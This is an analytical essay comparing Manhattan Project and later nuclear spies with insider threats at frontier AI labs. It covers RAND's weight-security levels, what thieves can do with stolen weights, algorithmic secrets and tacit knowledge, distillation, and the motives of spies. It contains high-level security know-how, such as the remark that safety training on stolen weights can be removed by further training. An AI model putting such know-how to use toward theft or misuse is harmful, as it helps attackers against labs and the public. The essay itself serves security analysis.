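# Which Lessons from Nuclear Spies Apply to Frontier AI Labs

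## The nuclear spies, the AI labs and how to compare them

Nuclear espionage is the theft of the designs, data and manufacturing methods behind nuclear weapons. The best-known cases come from the 1940s, when a few people inside the American and British bomb programs passed secrets to the Soviet Union. In the 1970s, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands copied European technology for enriching uranium and took it home. These people were insiders, meaning employees, soldiers or contractors who misused their authorized access. Governments responded with security clearances, rules that limited workers to the information their jobs required, polygraph tests and long investigations.

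Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now face a similar threat. The most prominent are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders often urge them to copy the nuclear measures. Whether they should copy a particular measure depends on how closely a company that sells AI to the public resembles a wartime weapons project in the ways relevant to that measure.

### The Manhattan Project

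The Manhattan Project was the American program, with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army took charge of it in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves, an engineer officer, in command. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs. Most of the money and labor went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where plants separated uranium-235, the rare form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from ordinary uranium, and to Hanford, Washington, where reactors made plutonium. Industrial firms and universities did much of this work under contract. The project employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and cost about $2 billion at the time.

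The Manhattan Project produced two kinds of bomb. The one dropped on Hiroshima fired one piece of uranium into another. The one dropped on Nagasaki used explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it was dense enough to set off a chain reaction, a method called implosion. The implosion bomb was much harder to design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, copied it.

The Manhattan Project only partly earned its reputation for secrecy. The historian Alex Wellerstein says its security work had three aims: keeping out the Axis powers, keeping out allies such as the Soviet Union, and keeping scientists, Congress and the public from seeing the whole project. It achieved the first and third but failed at the second. Groves later told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions, and had not set out to find disloyal people. This weakens the case for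 using the project as a model for stopping insiders.

### Seven insiders

Seven people supply most of the evidence on nuclear insiders. Five worked inside the Manhattan Project, and the other two belong to later decades.

| Insider | Role | Place | Years with access | What he took, or allegedly took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist, a German refugee on the British team | Birmingham, New York, Los Alamos, then Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory | 1941–50 | The implosion design; data on separating uranium isotopes |
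| Theodore Hall | Physicist, aged 19 when he volunteered to spy | Los Alamos | 1944–46 | The implosion design, independently of Fuchs; methods of uranium separation |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Los Alamos | 1944–46 | Sketches of parts for the implosion bomb; a sample of part of its trigger |
| George Koval | Army technician who monitored radiation safety | Oak Ridge; Dayton, Ohio | 1944–46 | Production data, including on polonium, an ingredient of the bomb's trigger |
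| Oscar Seborer | Army technician trained in electrical engineering | Oak Ridge, Los Alamos | 1944–46 | Bomb information whose exact content is still unclear; he worked on firing circuits |
| A.Q. Khan | Metallurgist at a subcontractor | Amsterdam and Almelo, Netherlands | 1972–75 | Designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and details of their suppliers |
| Wen Ho Lee | Scientist who wrote weapons simulation code | Los Alamos | 1978–99 | Copied simulation codes to an unsecured network and portable tapes. **No court convicted him of espionage**, and prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to China, as investigators had suspected. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling defense information |

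Only Fuchs and Hall were physicists working on the bomb itself. Greenglass made parts, Koval checked radiation levels, and Khan worked for a firm that most of the Dutch nuclear industry would have regarded as a minor supplier. A lab that watched only its star researchers would have missed more than half of this list.

The list is unavoidably biased because it includes only people who were eventually identified, in Seborer's case not publicly until 2019. Patterns among known spies may therefore partly reflect who gets caught. The table includes Lee to illustrate a different kind of failure, in which a security program focuses on the wrong person or the wrong crime.

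### What a frontier lab holds

The most valuable single object in a frontier lab is the file containing a model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with this file and enough computing power can run the model without the lab's monitoring and restrictions.

RAND (2024), an American research organization, focused its study of AI security on the weights because they contain the results of everything expensive that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy costs far less, under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) by RAND's estimate. A thief also needs the architecture, the model's structure before training, but might be able to work that out from the weights. The defender's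 one natural advantage is that frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes their transfer easier to notice or block than an email.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and findings that let a lab train better models or train them more cheaply, have no such bulk. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) called them much harder to secure because a secret can be a couple of lines of code. RAND made the same point about architecture, since an engineer can leave with it memorized and many more people need to know it than need to read the weights. Partly for that reason, RAND built its security levels around weights, so a high rating on its scale is weak evidence that a lab's ideas are safe.

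A lab also has plans, such as which models it will release, how much computing power it has ordered and which lines of research it has abandoned. It also has its staff's expertise, part of which is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgment that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not fully convey. Nobody can copy tacit knowledge onto a drive, but a competitor can try to hire the people who have it.

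### RAND's five security levels

To build its scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of frontier labs. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and estimated which attackers could carry out each. A system reaches a given level if it can probably stop operations by the corresponding kind of attacker.

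| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate, opportunistic effort | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider threat program |
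| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; occasional integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

RAND's scale includes insiders only from SL3 up, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The nuclear cases fit SL3 only loosely, because RAND grades an operation by the resources behind it and lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among the methods an attacker may use. A resentful employee acting alone belongs at SL3, but Fuchs had a courier and a foreign intelligence service behind him, which puts him closer to SL4 or SL5.

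The experts agreed fairly well about the lower security levels but much less about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

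The labs do not publish SL ratings, so every placement is an estimate. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working toward SL5, guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, places them broadly at SL3, with scattered SL4 measures. One example is Anthropic's rule that only pre-approved software may run on employees' devices.

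The firmest evidence comes from Anthropic's account of its own limits. In a February 2026 risk report, the company wrote that it designed its weight protections against most non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". It put "sophisticated insiders" and state programs that specifically target the company out of scope. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as anyone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights, so the term covers people with no training in espionage. A modern Fuchs would meet this definition as soon as he had a working account. According to a security blogger's reading of the next edition, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept the exclusion and added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against the excluded attackers.

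This makes "broadly SL3" look a little generous. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so a lab that excludes employees with access to the weights has arguably not reached that level for insider threats, however well it defends against criminal hackers.

The labs' stated ambitions are higher. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends security at about SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and SL4 once models can automate AI research, provided the whole field does the same. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy also recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Little of this is binding. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such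 frameworks in 2025 and noted that most efforts to manage AI risk remained voluntary.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, sets July 2027 as the target for a broad hardening of the company's internal systems. It also describes as plausible that the company's AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The capability that most clearly warrants SL4 may therefore arrive before the hardening is complete.

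### Who draws the nuclear comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for nuclear-style secrecy in a long 2024 essay. He argued that labs protect their technology no better than an ordinary software startup would, even though they say it will decide the military balance. His greatest fear was that a rival would steal the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself, then use it to automate its own research and wipe out the American lead. He saw the theft of algorithmic secrets as a more immediate danger because labs are already developing the methods that later models will depend on. He thought these secrets together could help a thief as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power.

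His remedies come largely from the classified world. Data centers would be cut off from outside networks and physically protected like a secure military base. Researchers would work in sealed government-style rooms, under intense vetting, constant monitoring and strict separation of projects. He did not believe companies could do this without the state. He answered the objection that these measures would slow research by arguing that a single lab loses by adopting them first but the country gains, because it is better to progress at 90 percent of full speed and keep the results than to go at full speed and have them stolen.

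That comparison assumes that strict measures keep secrets in and that everything leaks without them. The Manhattan Project had strict measures and still lost the implosion design twice. Aschenbrenner's own historical example is about publication. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements on graphite, a material for controlling chain reactions. German physicists had made a faulty graphite measurement and, with nothing to check it against, turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner regards as the wrong path that doomed their program. The episode is a good argument for being careful about what to publish, but it isn't evidence about insiders, because nobody in Fermi's group was spying for Germany.

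His comparison with quantitative trading firms is a better argument. An employee could give away a firm's edge in an hour's conversation, yet these firms, which are private companies like the labs, seem to keep their secrets without an army's help.

Guive Assadi's study of nuclear espionage covers the spies in much more detail and draws more tentative lessons. Assadi thinks spying matters most when a leader's advantage consists of a few abstract insights, as with implosion, and less when progress comes mainly from building larger models with known techniques. That is true of stolen ideas but not of stolen weights, which become more attractive to a thief as more is spent on training them.

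On balance, Assadi favors efforts to prevent AI espionage, even by people with no stake in which side wins, because spying leaves the leader less room for caution and makes rivals more hostile to each other. But Assadi also warns that countermeasures can do harm. Secrecy can make dangerous systems harder for outsiders to understand, and secrecy rules tend to remain after they are no longer needed. Background checks may push good researchers from a careful lab to a careless one. In the 1950s the United States deported the Chinese-born engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

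Aschenbrenner and Assadi agree that theft would make AI development more dangerous. They disagree about how much damage the protective measures do, which depends on the measure and is hard to settle for secrecy in general.

### A test for each lesson

Most nuclear advice to AI labs has the form "the weapons programs did this, so the labs should". A fair test of such advice first sets out, step by step, how the measure was supposed to stop a spy. It then lists the conditions the measure depended on, such as wartime law, a workforce of citizens or secrets that existed only on paper, and checks whether a frontier lab meets them. If it does, the lesson transfers. If some conditions fail but the lab can replace them, the lesson needs changing. If the measure can't work without the missing conditions, the lesson is misleading. The nuclear outcome needs the same scrutiny, because a measure that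 failed in 1945 for reasons specific to that time might work today.

The most famous security measure was isolating the bomb designers in the desert. The Army put them on a fenced mesa at Los Alamos, censored their mail and restricted their travel. A spy who cannot write freely or meet a stranger has no way to deliver secrets. Isolation required the work to fit on one site, the staff to accept confinement, the product to need no contact with the outside world, and people to seldom leave.

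The last condition failed even then. Hall made contact with the Soviets while on leave in New York, Fuchs met his courier in Santa Fe, and Greenglass handed over his sketches in Albuquerque. At an AI lab the other conditions fail too, so the lesson is misleading when applied to people. Thiergart considered it extremely hard to move frontier engineers to the desert, since none of them want to go and no lab can draft them. Commercial models are also in constant contact with outsiders because they have to be available online around the clock, which RAND described as a serious constraint on isolating them.

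Isolation works better for the weights, because a file, unlike a scientist, never has to leave the site. RAND's SL5 keeps weights on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving users. It is still unclear how much productivity this would lose. In May 2026 Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure the loss of productivity and without matching physical security, and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. The lesson of Los Alamos therefore needs changing for AI labs, which should isolate the weights but let engineers go home, accepting that they leave knowing the algorithmic secrets.

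## What a thief can use: documents, know-how and model files

A lab that isolates its model weights but not its engineers has judged that theft of the weights would be worse than theft of what the engineers know. Whether that is right depends on what a thief could do with each. The Soviet bomb program is the best-documented case of a state using stolen technology, and its scientists found the technology much harder to use than the quality of the stolen documents would suggest.

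### What the Soviet Union received

Spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Some of it covered factories rather than bombs. Russell McNutt, an engineer at a firm that designed plants for Oak Ridge, supplied plant designs. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, supplied data on a reactor there and 162 micrograms of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb held hundreds of millions of times that much, so the sample could be used only for study.

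The most valuable item was the implosion design, which both Fuchs and Hall supplied. It also weakened the West's control over bomb materials by helping the Soviets get around a shortage of good uranium ore. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best ore, and separating enough uranium-235 from what was left would have been slow and expensive. The poorer ore was good enough for reactors that make plutonium. But reactor-made plutonium gives off stray neutrons, which would set off a gun-type bomb too early and make it fizzle, so a plutonium bomb needed implosion.

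Getting the design twice mattered because the Soviets did not trust their own spies. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, wrote in a 1995 review for The New York Review of Books that Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, feared the material from Britain was planted disinformation. Stalin and Beria also had a list ready of scientists to arrest if the bomb failed. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, explained that a lone source may exaggerate what he knows or be a double agent. At Los Alamos the Soviets had a senior physicist, a junior physicist and a machinist, who each saw the bomb from a different position. Even so, Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, had his staff check everything again.

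Most of the Soviet scientists did not know that the ideas came from spying, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell them. According to a Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) article, he proposed promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and his colleagues worked them out for themselves.

An AI lab can't count on a thief having these doubts. A thief can check whether a weights file is genuine by running it. A stolen training method takes longer to check, and some methods show their value only at large scale, but a small trial run still costs far less than a nuclear test, and nobody's life depends on the result. A lab would therefore be wrong to conclude from the nuclear record that a single leak is tolerable. For the same reason, planting false secrets would probably do little to protect weights, though false secrets about algorithms might waste some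 of a rival's time.

### How much time the theft saved

David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American design. It tested its first in 1949, so by his estimate spying saved two or three years. This is an expert's judgment, and nobody has a model to check it against.

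Michael Gordin, another historian, argued in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that the stolen data certainly spared the Soviets a lot of uncertainty, but that they spent so much effort checking and adapting it that whether they saved any time is an open question. Khariton's recollection supports him. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, quotes Khariton as saying that what Fuchs supplied "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". Haynes takes nearly the opposite view. He told the museum that the Soviets could finish in a fraction of the time and cost because the Americans had already tried the approaches that failed.

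These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a program can repeat every experiment on its chosen route and still save time by not trying the others. The dates also suggest that the Soviets were held up by plutonium production rather than bomb design. Their first plutonium production reactor started only in June 1948, and they tested the bomb fourteen months later, so even a perfect design in 1946 would have had to wait for plutonium. Spying probably saved the most time by giving Kurchatov the confidence to bet early on plutonium and implosion. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Harold Agnew, a later director of Los Alamos, also attributed the benefit to confidence. He thought the real obstacle was building the industry, and that the Soviets had saved about a year by finding a large cache of uranium oxide through Germany. If so, that find saved a third to a half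 as much time as Holloway credits to all the spying.

The hydrogen bomb is the closest we have to a case without useful espionage. Fuchs reported on early American ideas for it, but those ideas turned out to be misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. The Americans tested their design in 1952. The Soviets still tested a first thermonuclear device in 1953 and a more advanced one, similar in principle to the American design, in 1955. A strong rival can evidently close a gap of a few years unaided, so protecting secrets gives only a limited lead. Even a short lead can matter a great deal, though. According to Haynes, one reason Stalin gave for approving North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 was that the Soviet Union now had the atomic bomb.

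### What the United States published

Some of the help came from the US government, which published a history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth in August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Smyth Report explained the gun-type bomb in principle and described in general terms how the Americans had produced plutonium and enriched uranium, but it left out implosion.

Officials published the Smyth Report partly because they thought citizens should know about such an important matter, and partly because they expected the Soviets to learn most of it anyway. They also wanted to make clear what tens of thousands of former employees could and could not discuss. Even the security-minded Groves approved, because he thought the secrets worth keeping were the advanced technical details. His critics thought the outline of the program would help the Soviets more, and Gordin judges that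 they were more right than wrong. The Soviets used the report as a guide to separation methods, a checklist of problems and a textbook for thousands of new engineers, while their spies supplied some of the details it had deliberately left out.

This lesson applies to AI labs. A lab that guards its code but announces which approach finally worked is making the same choice Groves made about what to keep secret. A company that sells products can't avoid some disclosure, because releasing a model shows every competitor that its abilities are achievable. Publication also lets outsiders examine a model's dangers, which is a good reason not to stop publishing entirely. But if the security team never reads technical reports and conference talks before they go out, other people decide how much of the program's outline to reveal.

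### Why documents were not enough

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi offered an explanation for the trouble the Soviets had. They argued that designing and building nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the kind that lets someone ride a bicycle. In their view, if one generation stopped making nuclear weapons, a later one would partly have to reinvent them, even if it had all the documents.

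In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join Los Alamos because the job would be too easy once the plutonium arrived. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had assumed were trivial.

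MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories about how they worked. The designers had the world's fastest computers, but they said their simulation programs left out important physics and that they considered a prediction within 25 percent of an explosion's measured yield pretty good. Knowing when to trust a program took experience. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers. One designer tried to write the knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

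The histories of later programs are the best evidence, since several countries had a working design to start from:

- The Soviet Union had Fuchs's documents but nobody from the Manhattan Project. It took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. The hardest parts were practical ones, such as casting large, uniform blocks of explosive and making them detonate at the same instant.
- Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs. They wrote a manual from memory to avoid repeating the American work. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not attack. They could not stop the explosive charges from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with PVC tape. They took five years and ended up with a different design.
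- Pakistan received a detailed, tested bomb design from China, according to US officials, and still needed several years to master implosion.
- Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software. It had no finished design when war interrupted it in 1991, partly because it lacked skilled staff.

The British case doesn't fit the theory well. If know-how depends on people, Britain should have built a bomb before the Soviet Union, which had only documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that Britain had less money for producing plutonium and that other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff. That explanation is plausible, but it means that speed depended on resources at least as much as on experience.

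They raised several objections to their own argument. Many of the designers they interviewed opposed a nuclear test ban and so had an interest in saying that only testing could maintain their judgment, although the minority who favored a ban agreed about the judgment. The designers had also spent their careers on compact modern warheads with little room for error, whereas a large, crude bomb is more forgiving. All the foreign programs had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, so it is impossible to tell how long the design work alone would have taken. And the first tests by foreign programs all seem to have succeeded, which would be surprising if the skill were nearly impossible to acquire at a distance. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), the two conceded that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly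 quickly.

An American experiment in the 1960s, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, bears on that concession. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded on paper. They did not have to cast the explosives or machine the plutonium, the steps where the British and the Soviets got stuck.

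A modest claim survives the objections. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for the CIA's in-house journal, Michael Aaron Dennis concluded that a country without the know-how will probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but that this is unlikely to stop its program. The delay gives defenders time to notice the program and respond.

### Model weights

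The delay nearly disappears when the stolen item is a weights file. Dennis gives a similar example from biology. Laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA by a method called PCR, but now they buy a machine with that skill built in. Weights are an extreme case because they already reflect all the lab's choices about data, tuning and training. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compared stealing them to the Nazis obtaining an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison slightly understates the problem, since a thief can also make more copies of the file.

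*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the lead author of RAND's study of weight security. Nevo said that after stealing the weights, a thief still needs the architecture, some skill in machine learning and computers to run the model, but that these needs are fairly small compared with producing the weights. Safety training is not much of an obstacle, because a thief can remove it with some further training.

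So a lab can't rely on its staff's expertise to protect weights that have been stolen, though that expertise does protect the next model. A weights file doesn't record how the lab trained the model or which experiments failed, and a thief would have to learn this to build a successor. This is why Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would not help China much.

How long stolen weights stay valuable depends on what the thief wants them for. They become less valuable to a company or country trying to compete as better models appear, although Nevo thought a theft could still put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But someone who wants to do harm, for example by making a weapon, can use the stolen model just as well after better ones appear. That danger falls only when defenses improve, or when equally capable models are so easy to get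 that the stolen one adds nothing.

Aschenbrenner most feared losing a model that can do AI research by itself. Such a model would be an exception to both patterns, because it would contain the know-how that earlier model files lacked. If such models arrive as soon as Anthropic thinks plausible, labs will not be able to rely for much longer on thieves not knowing how to make the models they steal.

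### Chips and fissile material

Chips are a much weaker barrier to a thief who has a model's weights than plutonium was to the Soviets after they had the bomb design. People often compare the two because the thief still needs chips to run the model, just as the Soviets still needed plutonium to build the bomb.

Nobody would sell the Soviet Union plutonium. It had to find ore, mine it with prison labor, purify graphite and build reactors, and it had no bomb until it had enough metal for a critical mass. A thief who needs chips to run a stolen model can buy or rent them commercially, and a rival AI company already owns many. The thief needs enough hardware to hold the model, but each chip beyond that minimum allows more use.

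The computing power a thief needs depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. At Nevo's 2024 figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, a small group could generate a billion tokens, far more text than it could read, for roughly $5,000. A state that wanted to run 100,000 copies of the model around the clock, each producing 50 tokens a second, would generate about 430 billion tokens a day at a cost of about $2 million. A state could afford that, but it would need a large stock of advanced chips. Chip restrictions can therefore limit a rival state's use of a stolen model, but they do almost nothing to limit a terrorist's.

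The Western monopoly on good uranium ore would have delayed the Soviets more if the implosion design had not leaked, because that design made poorer ore sufficient. Stolen algorithms could weaken controls on chips in the same way. A method that trains an equally good model with a third of the computing power would help a restricted buyer as much as tripling its chips. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold, and complained that American labs were leaking algorithmic advances of similar value. Both numbers are guesses, but the nuclear lesson that controls on materials and controls on information depend on each other seems to transfer well.

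### Algorithmic secrets

An algorithmic secret is the closest thing in AI to the implosion design, because both are ideas that a competent rival can use. Fuchs needed a courier for his papers, but an engineer may be able to memorize an algorithmic secret.

Aschenbrenner observed that many people at a lab may need to know the basic idea of a breakthrough, but probably only dozens need the details of how to implement it. A rival loses time working out those details. Gwern Branwen, a writer who did much to popularize the view that AI progress comes from scale, warned people trying to reproduce such work not to underestimate the tweaking it takes. If the idea is likely to get out anyway, the lab should put its strictest controls on the settings, code and records of failed runs.

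Failed runs deserve more protection than they usually get. According to Haynes, much of what the Soviets gained was knowledge of what not to try. Such knowledge is easy to remember, and a rival needs very little skill to use it. "We spent two months on that and it didn't work" may help a competitor more than a page of code, and employees are less likely to think of such a remark as a secret.

Aschenbrenner's figures also give a rough idea of how fast these secrets lose value. He put algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, which means the same result needs about a third as much computing power each year. At that rate, the tenfold to hundredfold gain he claimed for the secrets together amounts to a lead of two to four years, assuming the rival would have discovered none of them by itself and could put all of them into practice. The Soviet hydrogen bomb counts against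 the first assumption, and the British and Soviet experience with the atomic bomb makes the second doubtful, so two to four years is best read as an upper limit.

### Know-how that leaves with people

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, has said that doctoral students learn from their advisers a "taste" for which questions are worth working on, partly by watching an adviser's face when they suggest a problem.

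Hiring an experienced person is an old way to acquire a technique. In the 1930s, physicists who tried to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often failed when they had only the published papers to work from. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimenters in the United States, brought in a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented the cyclotron. The Soviet bomb program could not recruit experienced people this way. Two of the Manhattan Project spies, Koval and Seborer, moved to the Soviet Union, but distrust limited their usefulness there. An AI researcher who changes jobs does not face that distrust and usually breaks no law.

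The nuclear lesson that people carry more knowledge than documents do therefore needs adapting for AI labs. The Manhattan Project could try to keep its staff from talking to rivals, whereas an AI company has to persuade its staff to stay. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked in many different parts of Los Alamos, yet its knowledge still had large gaps. This suggests that a rival gains much more by hiring a whole team that covers data, training and infrastructure than by hiring one famous researcher, who probably takes only a narrow part of what the lab knows.

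Know-how about particular tools goes out of date as the tools change, or becomes worthless when someone builds it into software everyone can buy, but judgment lasts longer. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, American weapons laboratories have used experiments and supercomputers to train a new generation since nuclear testing ended, and senior managers still say that the arsenal's reliability ultimately depends on expert judgment.

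### Whether scale makes spying matter less

Assadi claims that spying matters less when progress comes from scale. This rests on the scaling hypothesis, the view that existing techniques will produce transformative AI if developers make models large enough. Assadi's claim would have been sound for nuclear weapons, where the spending produced uranium and plutonium and a spy could carry off only tiny amounts, but spending on AI produces a file that a thief can copy whole.

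The claim holds up better for ideas than for weights, though with two reservations. Scaling requires a lot of engineering, and Assadi accepts that spies can pass on engineering detail, as the 10,000 pages show. More importantly, ideas are worth more at larger scale, so a rival with many chips gains more from a stolen efficiency method than a rival with few. A method that halves the computing power needed for training saves $500,000 on a $1 million run and $500 million on a $1 billion run.

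Assadi is clearly right only when a rival is short of chips and cannot get the weights, and the leader's methods are mostly public, because there is then little worth stealing. The last condition does not hold, since frontier labs stopped publishing their main advances some years ago.

### Copying a model from its answers

A competitor may be able to use distillation instead of a spy. It sends many questions to someone else's model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports OpenAI's suggestion that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, built its R1 model partly by distilling OpenAI's o1. The article describes distillation as partly reconstructing a model's weights, which is a little misleading, because the copy has its own weights and reproduces some of the original's behavior. Researchers have, however, extracted parts of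 an OpenAI model's actual weights by querying it.

The DeepSeek case shows how hard it is to say what a theft contributed. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek had strong researchers and knew from o1 that the approach worked. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, which limited what anyone could copy. Even if DeepSeek used distillation, as alleged, how much it contributed to R1 is as uncertain as how much Fuchs contributed to the Soviet bomb.

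Distillation requires a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it, and the imitator learns only what the answers reveal. But vetting, compartments and polygraphs do nothing to prevent it, because the culprit is a customer rather than an employee. Defenses include watching for accounts that send suspiciously many questions and hiding the model's reasoning. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is not yet a reliable way to put a model online and know that nobody can extract sensitive information from it. Nuclear history offers little guidance here, because a test explosion showed rivals that a bomb was possible but gave them nothing like a model's answers to learn from.

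The lifetimes in this table are rough judgments, since nobody has measured them.

| Asset | What a thief still needs | How long it stays valuable | Closest nuclear parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, stolen to do harm | The architecture, modest skill and a few chips | Until defenses improve or equally capable models are easy to get, possibly years | A finished bomb that the thief can duplicate; no known case |
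| Model weights, stolen to compete | Many chips, and the training recipe in order to build a successor | Months for a close rival, perhaps years for one far behind; much longer if the model can do AI research | A finished bomb without the factory |
| Algorithmic secrets | Training chips, data and engineers who can fill in the details | Until rivals find the same thing, perhaps one to four years | The implosion design, and knowledge of which routes had failed |
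| Tacit knowledge | The people who have it, preferably a whole team, and the resources for them to work | Short for particular tools, many years for research judgment | The British scientists who went home from Los Alamos |
| A model's answers, collected for distillation | A capable model to train, and training chips | Until better models appear, probably months | None close; a test explosion proved only that a bomb would work |

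## Why insiders steal: belief, money and foreign recruitment

A rival that wants a lab's weights or methods can try to hack its computers or look for an employee who will hand them over. Intelligence officers use the acronym MICE for the reasons an employee might agree: money, ideology, compromise (meaning blackmail) and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traced the term to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected in 1979, and considered MICE a more or less common-sense view.

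The atomic spies of the 1940s acted mostly from ideology. Money mattered more to the Americans who spied during the rest of the Cold War. In the best-known cases at AI companies, the allegations involve a new job or a new business, motives that the MICE framework (money, ideology, coercion and ego) doesn't capture very well.

### Fuchs and Hall explain themselves

Fuchs dictated his confession on January 27, 1950, to William Skardon, an officer of the British security service. Fuchs was a Communist who had fled Germany in 1933, and he told Skardon that he decided to inform the Soviets after he joined the British bomb project. He believed that the Soviets were building a new world, and that the Western Allies were deliberately letting the Soviet Union and Germany fight each other to the death.

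The end of Fuchs's statement, in the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, describes how his spying went beyond what he first intended. He meant only to tell the Soviets that work on a bomb was under way, but they asked for details and he agreed. For a while he gave them mainly his own results, but at Los Alamos he passed on the principle of the plutonium bomb, which he called "the worst I have done". After the war, at Harwell, he began to hold material back, and he handed over information for the last time in early 1949. He connected his doubts with the people he met there. Most of his earlier English friends had been left wing, but at Harwell he met people of all kinds and came to admire their "deep rooted firmness".

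Fuchs had reasons to stress his regrets when confessing to an interrogator, but his account suggests that a spy's motive can weaken when his surroundings change, and that someone may start with a disclosure he considers harmless. His colleagues would have had trouble noticing this. According to Time's *East Germany Return of the Traitor*, Fuchs said he kept his Communist and democratic loyalties in "two separate compartments", and so did not feel he was betraying his British and American friends.

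The best record of Hall's reasons comes from KGB files. *Yellow Notebook No.1* contains Alexander Vassiliev's copy of a report by Sergei Kurnakov, a journalist in New York who worked for the KGB. In October 1944 Hall, aged 19 and on leave from Los Alamos, wanted to speak to a Soviet official but did not know any. He tried the office of a Soviet film distributor, whose director sent him to Kurnakov. They talked about politics and education for almost an hour while Hall grew more nervous and started biting his nails.

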